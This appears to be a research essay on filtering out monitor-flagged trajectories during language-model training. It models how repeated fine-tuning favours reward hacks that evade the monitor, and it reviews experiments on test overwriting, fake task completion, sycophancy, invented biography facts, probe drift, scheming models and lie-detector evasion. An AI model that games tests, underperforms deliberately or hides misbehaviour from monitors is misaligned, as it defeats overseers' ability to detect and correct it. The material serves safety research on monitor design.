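An honest mistake can get the same score as a hack. Kezendirane scripted three attempts at a version of the task with six orders. All three score 100%, although only half of the orders are right. In the first, the agent works through all six but makes errors in three. In the second, it completes three and removes the rest from its list. In the third, it completes three and marks the others complete without doing them. To tell the honest attempt from the hacks, Kezendirane undoes the suspected manipulation and recalculates the score. Restoring the removed orders or clearing the unsupported marks halves the score. The honest attempt has nothing to undo, so its score stays at 100%. This case needs a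 counterfactual label, which records whether the score would have been lower without the suspect action.

Measured recall depends heavily on which failures are labelled as cheating. In Kezendirane's main test of a stronger monitor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged 9 of 14 attempts to cheat and 1 of 35 honest failures, a recall of 64%. If a developer had labelled all the failures as cheating, the same flags would have given a recall of 10 in 49, or 20%. The honest failures would then have looked like a large class of misbehaviour that can evade the monitor.

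A model can also hack openly in a way that the monitor doesn't classify as a hack. Gemini flagged none of the 25 scripted cases of padding under any of the prompts, including one that defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress, even though 82 of its 100 explanations mentioned the extra orders. The older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B flagged all 25, but every explanation it gave was wrong about what had happened. With one version of the evidence, every explanation said that the agent had removed required orders. Whether padding counts as evadable or catchable therefore depends on which model is the monitor, although the agent hid nothing from either. Padding should again be labelled by its effect on the score, this time measured by removing the extra orders. The label can't come from the monitor's own judgement or from a list of known hacks, since both would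 record padding as harmless.

Deliberate concealment might also cause low recall. A developer can calculate recall without labelling concealment, because they only need to know whether each trajectory contains a hack and whether the monitor flagged it. But concealment may need a different remedy. Explaining padding to the monitor might be enough to catch it, whereas a model that actively hides its hacks could adapt to the new explanation. To label concealment, a developer would need evidence beyond the missed hack, such as reasoning that states a plan to hide it, or a change in behaviour when the model is told that nobody is monitoring it.

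Text that looks deceptive isn't enough to show that a model was trying to deceive. In the runs that Wong and colleagues trained against a judge, 2.1% of hacks ended by printing "All tests passed!", compared with none in the unmonitored runs. Training could have favoured the line simply because the judge was slightly less likely to flag answers that contained it.

A hack can also fail, as when an agent deletes a failing test and then another test fails, an example given in *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper labels 173,561 coding trajectories from Qwen3-8B in two ways. One label records whether the model tried a shortcut, and the other whether the shortcut also passed the visible tests while the code failed a hidden set. Where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained only on the success label detected successful exploits with AUCs between 0.882 and 0.987. For attempts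 in general, their AUCs were between 0.133 and 0.650. A figure below 0.5 means the monitor usually rated an attempt as less suspicious than other work on the same problem. This makes sense because its training data had presented failed attempts as harmless. Training on the attempt label raised the AUCs for attempts to between 0.962 and 0.998.

A developer who discards trajectories needs to label both whether the model attempted to misbehave and whether it succeeded. The first label is needed because training can promote the attempt itself, as it did when Wong and colleagues discarded only successful hacks. The second is needed because a failed attempt usually earns a low reward, which discourages the model from trying again. Discarding failed attempts would remove that deterrent, as Cursor found when it dropped invalid tool calls.

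### Misbehaviour that no single trajectory contains

Some kinds of misbehaviour cannot be correctly labelled one trajectory at a time. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities might lack the capability or might be underperforming on purpose, and the transcript could be identical in both cases. To tell the difference, a developer would have to compare many trajectories, for example to see whether the model fails tests that could restrict its release but solves equally hard problems elsewhere. The label "misaligned" would then apply to the model, or to its behaviour across a set of tasks.

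Sycophancy raises a milder version of this problem. In the medical task used by Wong and colleagues, a wrong answer that agrees with the patient's mistaken suggestion may not be sycophantic, because the model might have given the same answer without the suggestion. The only way to find out is to ask again without it. Kezendirane's labels have a similar limit, since they describe actions and can't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

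The formulas for a single batch rely on counts of misbehaving trajectories, so they don't apply to misbehaviour that exists only as a pattern across trajectories. A developer can still discard the trajectories that a monitor flags, but would have to compare the trained models on matched sets of tasks to find out whether this had weakened the pattern.

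## What repeated training on the remaining trajectories selects for

Discarding flagged trajectories once changes the rates of different forms of misbehaviour in a batch only modestly. But training repeats this over many steps, and the model trained on the remaining trajectories from one batch produces the next batch. A form of misbehaviour that gains a little each time can therefore become far more common than a single pass would make it.

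### A model of repeated fine-tuning

The effect is easiest to calculate for rejection sampling, in which the developer samples trajectories from a model, drops the poor ones and fine-tunes the model to imitate the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods in its area. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) gives a formal version, in which a verifier accepts or rejects samples, all drawn from the base model, and training raises the probability of the accepted ones. Suppose instead that the developer repeats the procedure, sampling each time from the newly trained model, and drops flagged trajectories as well as failures.

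Suppose also that fine-tuning makes the model reproduce the mix of behaviour in the kept set exactly. Each form of behaviour then grows or shrinks according to how often it survives both checks:

new share = old share × success rate × chance of passing the monitor ÷ total

The total is the sum of the same product over all forms, so that the new shares add up to 100%.

Suppose a model works honestly on 90% of trajectories, misbehaves in a catchable way on 9% and in an evadable way on 1%. Honest work succeeds 35% of the time, which is about how often the model trained by Wong and colleagues solved its coding problems when its hacking began to rise rapidly. Misbehaviour always succeeds. The monitor flags 95% of catchable misbehaviour, 10% of evadable misbehaviour and 5% of honest trajectories.

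An honest trajectory then has a 0.35 × 0.95 = 33.25% chance of surviving, compared with 5% for a catchable hack and 90% for an evadable one. From a first batch of 10,000, the developer would keep about 2,993 honest trajectories, 45 catchable hacks and 90 evadable ones. Evadable hacks rise from 1% of the batch to 2.9% of the kept set, mostly because so many honest attempts failed.

The table shows the model over five rounds, with and without discarding flagged trajectories. The developer drops failures in both cases. "Undetected" is the share of all trajectories that contain misbehaviour the monitor would miss, including the few catchable hacks it fails to flag.

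| After round | Discarding: misbehaving | of which evadable | Undetected | No discarding: misbehaving | of which evadable | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 7.5% | 6.8% | 47.6% | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 18.1% | 18.1% | 16.2% | 72.2% | 7.2% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 37.4% | 37.4% | 33.6% | 88.1% | 8.8% | 11.9% |
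| 5 | 61.8% | 61.8% | 55.6% | 95.5% | 9.5% | 12.9% |

(All "evadable" figures are shares of all trajectories.)

Discarding flagged trajectories lowers total misbehaviour in every round. After five rounds, about 62% of trajectories misbehave with discarding and about 95% without it. But nearly all of the misbehaviour that remains with discarding is evadable, while without it, evadable misbehaviour accounts for 9.5 of the 95 percentage points. Discarding leaves less undetected misbehaviour after the first round (2.7% against 3.3%), but more from the second round on, and more than four times as much by the fifth.

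A developer who stopped after one round would be pleased, because misbehaviour has more than halved by then. The metrics developers usually monitor would look good for much longer. With discarding, the flag rate falls from 13.2% at the start to 5.6% after two rounds, and rises only to 8.1% by round five. The share of attempts that pass the tests rises from 41.5% to 75%. A developer could not tell from these two measures that most of the passing attempts are now hacks.

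### Why the evadable form takes over

In this example, the monitor flags 10% of evadable hacks and 5% of honest trajectories, so discarding flagged trajectories slightly slows the growth of evadable hacks relative to honest work. Without discarding, the ratio of evadable hacks to honest trajectories grows by a factor of 2.86 each round, because honest trajectories succeed 35% as often as hacks. With discarding, it grows by a factor of 2.71.

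Evadable hacks become so common because the filter removes the catchable hacks that compete with them. Without discarding, both kinds grow at the same rate, so the ratio of catchable to evadable hacks stays at nine to one, and evadable hacks can never exceed 10% of trajectories. With discarding, catchable hacks are almost gone after two rounds, and evadable hacks can expand until they fill the batch. Ward and colleagues describe the reverse effect, which they call preempting exploration, as one way their own method may work. A model that already performs hacks the monitor detects gains less extra reward from an undetectable hack, so it is less likely to adopt one.

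With enough rounds, the outcome doesn't depend on how common the evadable form was at the start. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that a generative model retrained repeatedly on curated samples of its own output converges to the regions of highest reward. In this example, the reward is the chance of passing both checks, which is highest for the evadable form. If that form started at 0.01% instead of 1%, it would still outnumber honest work, but after ten rounds rather than five.

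However, the form must occur at least sometimes. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025), which extends this result, assumes that the highest-reward set has a positive probability at the start. In a real batch of 10,000, a form with a rate of 0.01% would appear about once and could disappear by chance before it spread.

The model's other assumptions also matter. Real fine-tuning moves an AI only part of the way towards its training data, so five rounds in the model could correspond to many more in practice. Developers can also mix in other data. If half of each round's training data were unfiltered output from the original AI, the evadable form would level off at about 25% instead of taking over. The model also assumes that the AI learns each form of behaviour separately, so practising honest work discourages hacking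 only by taking up space in the data.

### An average recall can point the wrong way

In the first batch, the monitor catches 86.5% of all misbehaviour. A second monitor, with the same 5% false positive rate, catches 80% of every form. Its overall recall is slightly lower, but every hack has a 20% chance of surviving, well below the 33.25% for honest work. After five rounds, misbehaviour has risen from 10% to 62% with the first monitor, but with the second it has fallen to 0.9% and keeps falling.

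*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar problem in reinforcement learning with GRPO, where a verifier sometimes rewards wrong answers and rejects right ones. It groups a model's answers into recurring types and finds that types with above-average reward displace the others, much as in natural selection. If the error rates are the same for all bad answers, the outcome depends only on the sign of J, the probability that the verifier rewards a good answer minus the probability that it rewards a bad one. Bad answers die out if J is positive, with verifier errors only slowing the process, and take over if J is negative.

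Suppose a developer treated the tests and the monitor together as one verifier and applied this rule to the example. At the start, honest trajectories survive 33.25% of the time and misbehaving ones 13.5%, so J is about +0.20 and misbehaviour should die out. After one round, the monitor is unchanged but two-thirds of the remaining misbehaviour is evadable, so misbehaving trajectories now survive 62% of the time and J is about −0.28. Rad and colleagues point out that both rates may drift during training, in which case J gives only the current direction of learning.

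*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) lists four theoretical treatments of unreliable verifiers, including one based on J, and notes that all four assume independent errors. It contrasts them with work by Egashira and colleagues, who found that systematic errors can make training stall or collapse, and that which of these happens depends on the pattern of errors rather than the overall error rate. The difference between the two monitors above is an example of this.

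Real training can also be slower to settle than such models predict. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tracked the share of reward that went to wrong answers in three model families, using imperfect test suites with a positive J. As the theory predicts, the share didn't grow in any of them. But in two of the three it stayed flat instead of dying out, even when training ran twice as long. So it seems safer to use the five-round model for the direction of change than for its speed.

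### The recall needed to stop a form from growing

For each form of misbehaviour, there is a recall above which it loses ground to honest work. Write s for the success rate of honest work, k for the success rate of the hack, r for the monitor's recall on that hack and f for the false positive rate. The hack survives a round with probability k(1 − r) and honest work with probability s(1 − f). The hack loses ground when

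k(1 − r) < s(1 − f)

which rearranges to

r > 1 − (s / k)(1 − f)

With the numbers above, this is 1 − 0.35 × 0.95, or about 67%. The catchable form, at 95%, is far above the threshold, and the evadable form, at 10%, is far below it. (A form slightly above the threshold can still gain share for a round or two while the filter is clearing out more catchable forms.)

If hacks and honest work succeed equally often, s / k is 1 and the threshold is simply f, as for a single batch. The threshold is much higher when hacks succeed much more often than honest work. At a 5% false positive rate, it is 81% if honest work succeeds 20% of the time and 53% if it succeeds 49% of the time. These are the untrained model's success rates on the hard and easy problem sets that Wong and colleagues used. The monitor therefore doesn't have to be as good when the model is given easier problems.

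Honest work should also succeed more often as training goes on, but the five-round example holds its success rate at 35%. This improvement helps most against forms of misbehaviour that are already close to the threshold. At a recall of 10%, the evadable form would keep gaining until honest work succeeded about 95% of the time.

Not all the monitors that Wong and colleagues tested before training had enough recall to stop repeated training from favouring hacks. The required recalls below assume that honest work succeeds 35% of the time and hacks always succeed. At its middle threshold, their coding probe had 51% recall but would need 68%, given its false positive rate. At its low threshold, it had 88% and would need 79%, which accounts for the 40% of harmless answers it flagged. Qwen3 235B, the judge they used in most experiments, had 67.3% and would need 66.2%, which leaves almost no margin.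 A judge based on Kimi K2.5 had 87.1% and would need 66.6%.

These recalls are averages, but the condition applies to each form of hack separately. A judge with 87% recall overall could miss nine in ten hacks of some rare kind, and that kind would become more common. The calculation is most useful for finding what recall the monitor needs on the form it detects least reliably, which a developer can work out from how often honest work succeeds.

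### How much worse is undetected misbehaviour?

After five rounds, the developer in the example can choose between two bad models. One misbehaves on 62% of trajectories, and the monitor would miss nine-tenths of that misbehaviour. The other misbehaves on 95%, and the monitor would catch most of it. Which model is worse depends on how harmful missed misbehaviour is compared with caught misbehaviour.

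Let a detected act cost 1 and an undetected act cost u. With discarding, 55.6% of trajectories contain undetected misbehaviour and 6.2% contain detected misbehaviour. Without discarding, the figures are 12.9% and 82.6%. Discarding is worse when

55.6u + 6.2 > 12.9u + 82.6

that is, when u is greater than about 1.8.

The break-even point falls quickly with each round. After one round, discarding is better whatever u is, as long as undetected acts do some harm, because it reduces both detected and undetected misbehaviour. After two rounds, an undetected act would have to be about 115 times as harmful as a detected one to make discarding worse. This figure drops to 9.3 after three rounds and 3.3 after four. In the long run it approaches 1, because both models end up misbehaving all the time and differ only in whether the monitor detects it.

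A developer who can block or undo whatever the monitor catches might put u very high. For example, if a deployed coding model's flagged answers never reach a user, a detected hack does little harm beyond wasting computation. If nobody will run the monitor after training, the distinction between detected and undetected hacks no longer matters, so u is 1 and discarding is better at every round.

### Masked updates in reinforcement learning

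Fine-tuning on the kept set makes a hack rarer in the model if the hack is rarer in that set than in the original batch. Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation because it doesn't simply train the model to copy the kept set. Its updates depend on whether a kept trajectory did better or worse than the others, and the number of similar trajectories the monitor removed doesn't directly affect that comparison.

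Suppose a developer masks flagged trajectories, leaving them out of both the reward-based update and the mean. For a hack that always gets the same reward, the average push towards it per attempt, counting masked attempts as zero, is

(1 − recall) × (reward − mean reward of the kept set)

If the hack's reward is above the mean, this is positive for any recall below 100%. Better recall weakens the push but can't reverse it, so there is no equivalent of the 67% threshold. In practice, other parts of the training objective could cancel a weak enough push, such as the term that keeps a model close to its starting point.

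Penalising flagged attempts can make honest work score higher on average than hacking. Wong and colleagues give an example with a monitor that is right 90% of the time and a penalty of 3 points, the same as the reward for passing the tests. A hack earns 3.5 points but loses 3 of them nine times in ten, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for code that compiles and 3 more if it passes the tests, which happens 35% of the time. If the monitor wrongly flags a tenth of honest attempts, their average is 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25.

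The table below applies the same rewards to the starting mix from the fine-tuning example (90% honest, 9% catchable and 1% evadable), with the same recalls and false positive rate. The figures are illustrative, and each is the average push per attempt before the optimiser rescales it.

| | Honest work | Catchable hack | Evadable hack | Gap between the two hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | −0.20 | +1.76 | +1.76 | 0 |
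| Discarding | −0.03 | +0.10 | +1.73 | 1.63 |
| Penalty of 3 points | +0.05 | −0.70 | +1.85 | 2.55 |

Discarding removes almost all of the training pressure towards the catchable hack. The penalty discourages that hack and gives honest work a slightly above-average reward. Neither method meaningfully reduces the pressure towards the evadable hack, which is about as strong as with no monitor. It is slightly stronger with the penalty, because penalties on other trajectories lower the mean reward.

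A larger penalty can discourage forms of hacking that the monitor catches less often. With these rewards, hacking scores lower on average than honest work when recall exceeds f + 1.95 / P, where f is the false-alarm rate and P is the size of the penalty. The 1.95 is the hack's 3.5 points minus the 1.55 that honest work earns on average. At f = 5%, a penalty of 3 points requires 70% recall, and one of 6 points, the largest weight Wong and colleagues tried, requires 37.5%. A penalty of 1.5 points isn't enough even for a hack that the monitor always catches. The penalty would have to exceed 39 points to discourage the evadable hack, which has 10% recall, and honest work would then lose about 2 points per attempt to false alarms.

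The effect of discarding also depends on which trajectories count towards the mean reward. Ward and colleagues explain that flagged trajectories tend to have higher rewards than the rest. If a developer masks them but still includes them in the mean, the remaining trajectories tend to fall below it, and training on balance discourages them. They found that this made the deployed version of their model less stable, so they took the mean over unflagged trajectories only.

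### Whether discarding gives a reason to hide

The main argument for discarding flagged trajectories is that it never punishes a model for being caught. Penalties give detected misbehaviour a lower reward than undetected misbehaviour, so a model can increase its reward by hiding what it does. According to this argument, if the developer discards detected misbehaviour instead, nothing in training pushes the model towards concealment, and it would become sneaky only by accident.

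The last column of the table shows how far this is true. The two hacks earn the same reward from the environment and differ only in how often the monitor flags them. With no monitor, training favours neither. With discarding, it favours the one flagged less often by 1.63 points per attempt, compared with 2.55 under the penalty, so in this example discarding produces about two-thirds as much pressure towards evading detection. This happens without any trajectory losing reward, because the model learns from successful attempts that the monitor misses but not from equally rewarded ones that it flags.

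Ward and colleagues ran into the same issue when designing their method, which confines updates from flagged trajectories to a set of removable parameters. They double the size of these updates to compensate for the parameters that don't receive them. Without the doubling, training would reinforce detected behaviour less than undetected behaviour, and the monitor would become an indirect reward signal even though it never changed a reward.

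When an attempt fails, training instead favours being flagged. A below-average reward would push the model away from whatever it did, but discarding the attempt removes that push, as with Cursor's invalid tool calls.

The defence is even weaker for repeated fine-tuning on successful trajectories. The developer trains only on the successes it keeps, so flagged successes and honest failures both have no effect. Discarding a hack is therefore equivalent to giving it a score of zero. In the five-round example, each evadable hack is 18 times as likely to survive a round as a catchable one, and that advantage persists even after every trajectory is a hack.

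When flagged attempts are discarded, reinforcement learning stops favouring hacks that are harder to detect once all the kept attempts at a problem earn the same reward, because none then has an advantage. A penalty continues to favour these hacks for as long as the monitor catches some hacks and misses others. If a model already hacks all the time, discarding should therefore do less than a penalty would to make its hacks harder to detect, although by then discarding has failed to prevent the hacking.

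### Resampling whole models

There is a situation in which discarding really does create no pressure to hide, and it is easy to confuse with repeated training. Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, and each idea has a 10% chance of working. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. For every misaligned model that fails, there is a very similar one that passes. (These numbers are hypothetical.)

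During training, developers could penalise models that fail the test. The easiest way for training to remove the penalty is to change a misaligned model slightly so that it passes but is still misaligned. Almost every model would then pass, and the chance that the resulting model is aligned would probably still be about 10%.

The other option is to leave the test until the end. If a model fails, the developer throws it away and trains a new one using another idea from the list. Out of 100 models, 18 pass, of which 9 are aligned and 9 are misaligned, so the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. On average, the developer needs between five and six attempts to get a model that passes.

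The second option is much better because rejecting a model doesn't affect the next one, which comes from the same list with the same 10% chance of success. No misaligned model has had an opportunity to adjust to the test. However many attempts the developer makes, the model they finally use has been through the filter once.

When a developer discards flagged trajectories during training, the model learns from the ones that remain and then generates the next batch. If the monitor missed a hack and the tests rewarded it, the next batch contains more of that hack, and the developer then applies the same selection to that batch.

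In the fine-tuning example, suppose the developer sampled all five batches from the original model, pooled them, discarded the failures and flagged trajectories, and trained once. However large the pool, misbehaviour would be 4.3%, with 2.9% evadable, the same as after round one. Sampling each batch from the latest model instead gives 62%. Both methods use the same monitor and the same number of sampled trajectories.

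Resampling also has weaknesses. The 50% figure assumes that the developer's ideas succeed or fail independently. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, trying more of them mainly gives misaligned models more chances to pass. Even a model that passes is unlikely to be aligned if aligned models are rare. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. Training several frontier models and discarding most of them would also be very expensive. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint is a cheaper approximation, but it only works as resampling if nothing learned after that checkpoint, including from missed misbehaviour, is carried into the new attempt.

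### When good behaviour generalises

The best reason for optimism, which none of these calculations include, is that a model trained mostly on honest work may become more honest in general, including in situations the monitor misjudges. If so, counting surviving trajectories overestimates the misbehaviour that will follow.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, the post that sorts models into aligned ones, detectable schemers and undetectable schemers, also gives a formula for how much generalisation would be enough. Its generalisation coefficient, R, is the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers after training against the monitor, divided by the same ratio without that training. An R of 1 means no generalisation. R could fall below 1 if, for example, the monitor were easy to fool and learning to fool it encouraged scheming.

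Training against the monitor avoids raising the probability of an undetectable schemer only if

R ≥ 1 + P(caught) / P(aligned)

where P(caught) is the probability of a detectable schemer and P(aligned) the probability of an aligned model, both before this training. The reason is that removing the detectable schemers frees up their share of the probability, and generalisation has to give all of it to aligned models.

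In the post's example, P(caught) is 0.6 and P(aligned) is 0.3, so R must be at least 3. The rise from 10% to 25% described earlier occurs when R is 1. If R is 2, the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers doubles to six to one, and the chance of an undetectable schemer is about 14%. If R is 3, the ratio is nine to one and the chance returns to 10%. The post concludes that there is too little evidence of such robust generalisation to justify training against the monitor in this case.

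The 0.6 would be the fraction of separately trained checkpoints, such as failed release candidates, that the monitor classifies as schemers. The 0.3 relies on a guess that the probability of undetectable scheming is at most 10%. This guess matters little, because even if undetectable schemers were almost impossible, P(aligned) couldn't exceed 0.4 and the required R would still be 2.5.

The case against training on what the monitor finds therefore grows stronger the more often it finds scheming. The post adds that this depends on where the examples come from. Many examples from one checkpoint might simply give training more to work with, whereas examples across many checkpoints suggest that the training process tends to produce schemers, some of which would become harder to detect under pressure. One commenter objects to training against such monitors by default, mainly because it destroys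 a useful measuring device. A reply defends such training for failures that are frequent but individually minor, such as deliberately underperforming on tasks.

The formula applies to whole models, so a developer can't insert the flag rate from one model's trajectories. If a model misbehaves on 10% of trajectories, its flag rate is weak evidence of how many other training runs would have produced a schemer. The post also assumes that training removes every detectable schemer, whereas discarding trajectories removes examples, and the model still learns from the rest.

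The arithmetic does carry over if the three classes are a single model's honest trajectories, catchable misbehaviour and evadable misbehaviour. In the starting batch of the fine-tuning example, 90% of trajectories are honest and 9% are catchable hacks. If training eliminated the catchable hacks, the ratio of honest to evadable trajectories would have to rise by a factor of 1 + 9 / 90 = 1.1 to keep the evadable rate at 1%. This factor is much lower than 3 because most of the starting trajectories are honest.

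But selection for success works against this generalisation. Each round of fine-tuning on kept successes multiplies the ratio of honest to evadable trajectories by 0.3325 / 0.90, or 0.37. To hold the evadable rate steady, generalisation would have to multiply the ratio by about 3 in the first round and by about 2.7 in each later round. If honest work succeeded as often as hacking, the same monitor would slightly improve the ratio, and generalisation would need to supply a factor of only about 1.04 in the first round.

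What a model learns from one trajectory could plausibly affect its behaviour in others, since all of its behaviour depends on the same parameters. Training on mostly honest trajectories could make the model less inclined to cheat at all. But if the kept trajectories include a growing number of rewarded hacks, the model could learn that cheating is acceptable. Catchable misbehaviour would then return along with the kind that evades detection, and the flag rate would rise enough for the developer to notice.

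## Experiments that removed flagged trajectories from training

Wong and colleagues ran the most direct test of how a real model generalises from the trajectories a developer keeps, a question that calculations can't settle. They discarded flagged answers in some runs and penalised them in others. They trained Qwen3-4B to write code, give medical advice and write biographies. Each condition had ten runs with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems. Runs lasted 400 steps, or 200 for biographies. The model answered without visible reasoning, so the monitors could use only its answers or its internal activations.

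The researchers counted a coding run as hacking if successful hacks outnumbered correct answers. They also counted a run as hacking if its share of correct answers fell below half the untrained model's, because a few penalised models had escaped the monitor by giving useless answers. To measure coding ability after training, they closed the loophole and ran the real tests.

### Discarding compared with penalties in the coding task

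The researchers first subtracted 3 points whenever a probe or judge flagged an answer. Most runs still ended in hacking. Models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, while models trained with the probe solved slightly fewer.

A model can get past a probe by writing answers that the probe already misjudges, or training can change how the model represents its answers internally, so that the same text gets a lower score. To tell these apart, Wong and colleagues ran the same answers through the trained and original models and compared the probe's scores. They call the difference representation drift. In the penalised runs, it averaged −0.24 on the probe's scale of 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12).

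When they discarded flagged answers instead, the probe's scores did not drift. But the model still learned to hack, through answers that the probe would also have missed in the original model. Judges read only the text, so there are no internal representations to protect, and discarding the answers they flagged brought no benefit.

The absence of drift is a little surprising, because in the previous section's worked example, discarding pushed the model towards less frequently flagged hacks about two-thirds as strongly as a penalty did. The timing of drift may explain this. In the penalised runs, the model first learned to hack in ways the probe missed, and drift began only after hacking had become dominant. Once hacking is dominant, most of the attempts kept after discarding earn the same reward, so discarding mostly stops favouring hacks that are harder to detect, while a penalty still favours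 them.

Avoiding drift has some value even if it doesn't stop hacking, because the developer can keep using the probe. In one penalised run, the model never learned to hack, but its representations drifted so far that the probe became much less sensitive to hacks. The developer could not have noticed this loss of sensitivity from the model's answers.

Wong and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off. Larger monitor penalties, relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps, were correlated with less hacking (−0.65) but also with more drift in the probe runs (−0.24). When penalties were small or rare, the model learned to hack without needing to evade the monitor. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers. Wong and colleagues class discarding as a low-signal method, meaning that it gives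 the model little information about the monitor and little reason not to hack.

An earlier round of experiments by the same researchers also found more hacking with discarding than with penalties, though it used 200 steps and only three runs per condition. Across all the monitors they tried, hacking rose above 20% in four runs with discarding and in one with penalties. With a judge as the monitor, two of the three discarding runs ended in hacking. However, discarding did less damage to coding ability, and models scored about 2.3% higher with it than with penalties from an equally accurate monitor.

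In one of those earlier runs, the probe came to flag more than half of all answers. This shrank the batch sharply, so the hacks that the probe missed had more influence over each update, and the model ended up hacking.

### Medical advice and biographies

In the medical task, half of the patients' leading questions suggest a wrong diagnosis. A correct answer earns 1.0, and a wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5. The untrained model already agreed with some wrong suggestions, so Wong and colleagues measured the change in the sycophancy rate instead of counting runs.

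The researchers' initial probe made no difference when they used it for penalties. They then lowered the probe's threshold, replaced some hard questions with easier ones, and discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. With these changes, sycophancy was 22.4 percentage points lower than in training without a monitor, and about the same as in a model trained with the loophole closed. Accuracy on questions with no leading suggestion fell by only 1.2 points. Removing any one of the three changes made the result worse.

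This is the study's best result for discarding, but the filter was very imprecise. In a test before training, the probe at its lower threshold caught 75% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flagged 48% of the others. Discarding the flagged answers would only halve the odds of sycophancy in a single batch. The task also gives the model more reason to be honest than the coding task does, because a sycophantic answer that the probe misses earns half as much as a correct answer, whereas a hack that overwrites the tests earns the same as a real solution.

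Judges did equally well on the medical task without discarding. With a lower threshold and easier questions, sycophancy fell by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy. So the result shows only that discarding helped with this probe, not that it is better than penalising in general.

The biography task scores detail, correctness and writing quality. Detail counts double, and this loophole leads the model to invent facts. The table gives average scores on the test set, with each component scored from 0 to 1.

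| | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Trained with the loophole closed | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Trained with no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Improved judge, penalties | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Improved probe, discarding | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

Discarding flagged biographies failed in experiments by Wong and colleagues, who counted a biography as a hack if it scored above 0.70 for detail and below 0.20 for correctness. The improved probe reduced hacking by 9 points, but the biographies were no more accurate than those from a model trained without a monitor. Replacing penalties with discarding made hacking slightly worse, as did using easier subjects. The improved judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points.

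The probe's inaccuracy on this task probably mattered more than the choice between discarding and penalising. It flagged 32% of acceptable biographies in a test before training, and it missed most of the hacks that emerged during training. The better result required both a stronger judge and a lower threshold.

Wong and colleagues claimed in an earlier abstract that their improvements reduced hacking in these two tasks "from 70-100% to 0%". In the full paper, they claim only that some interventions brought hacking back to its level before training, and that no method eliminated it without some loss of performance.

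### Monitors with random errors

A monitor's effect on training depended heavily on whether its misses followed a pattern. Wong and colleagues compared real monitors with the artificial ones described earlier, whose errors are random, so the model can't learn which hacks will escape. Before training, the real probe classified about 76% of coding answers correctly, and the real judge about 86%. When they used the monitors for penalties, the artificial ones with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving what the model learned about coding.

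The result at 70% is weaker than it sounds. With a penalty of 3 points, a hack would earn an average of 3.5 − 2.1 = 1.4 points against this monitor, while an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success would earn 1.55 − 0.9 = 0.65, so training should still favour hacking. Most runs with the real monitors also ended in hacking, so a monitor can match them without preventing hacking in most runs.

At 90% accuracy, honest work earns more reward than hacking, so the artificial monitor has a real advantage. But some of that advantage comes from its higher recall, not from the randomness of its errors. It catches 90% of hacks, while before training the real judge caught 67% and the real probe 51%. Accuracy doesn't show this difference because it combines performance on hacks with performance on harmless answers. A fairer test would compare a real monitor with an artificial one that had the same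 recall and false positive rate.

The study includes a nearly controlled comparison of two real judges. GLM 5.1, a more capable model than Qwen3 235B, had almost the same recall (67.0%) and false positive rate (4.2%) on the coding benchmark. When the researchers used each judge to assign penalties, the model trained with GLM 5.1 hacked less and solved 19.4% of the test problems, against 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Since the two judges performed almost equally on the benchmark, the difference must have come from how well each judged the answers the model learned to write.

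These results support the view that random misses do less harm than misses that follow a pattern. They don't show whether the rates of caught and missed misbehaviour rise together across tasks, because the coding environment has only one loophole.

In the earlier experiments, the researchers also tested both methods with less accurate artificial monitors, which missed hacks at random. Even then, penalties suppressed hacking better than discarding did, although they impaired learning more. This is what the calculation for masked updates in the previous section would predict.

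### How much recall is enough?

The experiments in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) varied the detector's recall directly, but flagged answers went to a better reviewer instead of being discarded. The results show how the trained model's honesty depends on the detector's recall, but they don't apply directly to discarding flagged trajectories.

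Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples. Each example gives an assistant background facts, some of them sensitive, and a question about them. It also includes a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's assistant about rumours of a problem, and the background facts include an incident in which the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The researchers trained the lie detector, a simple probe on the model's activations, on 5% of the examples.

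Cundy and Gleave simulated cheap reviewers, who are assumed to prefer a lie when the detector hasn't flagged it, and expensive reviewers, who are assumed to prefer the truth. An undetected lie beats the truthful answer in about 73% of comparisons, and a detected lie does so in about 12%. These comparisons are used to train a reward model, which scores the main model's new answers during reinforcement learning. The detector plays no other part in training.

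Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO. When the detector's recall was below about 75%, the rate of deceptive answers jumped to over 85%. In one run with 95% recall, 8% of the trained model's answers were lies, while in another with 57% recall, 93% were.

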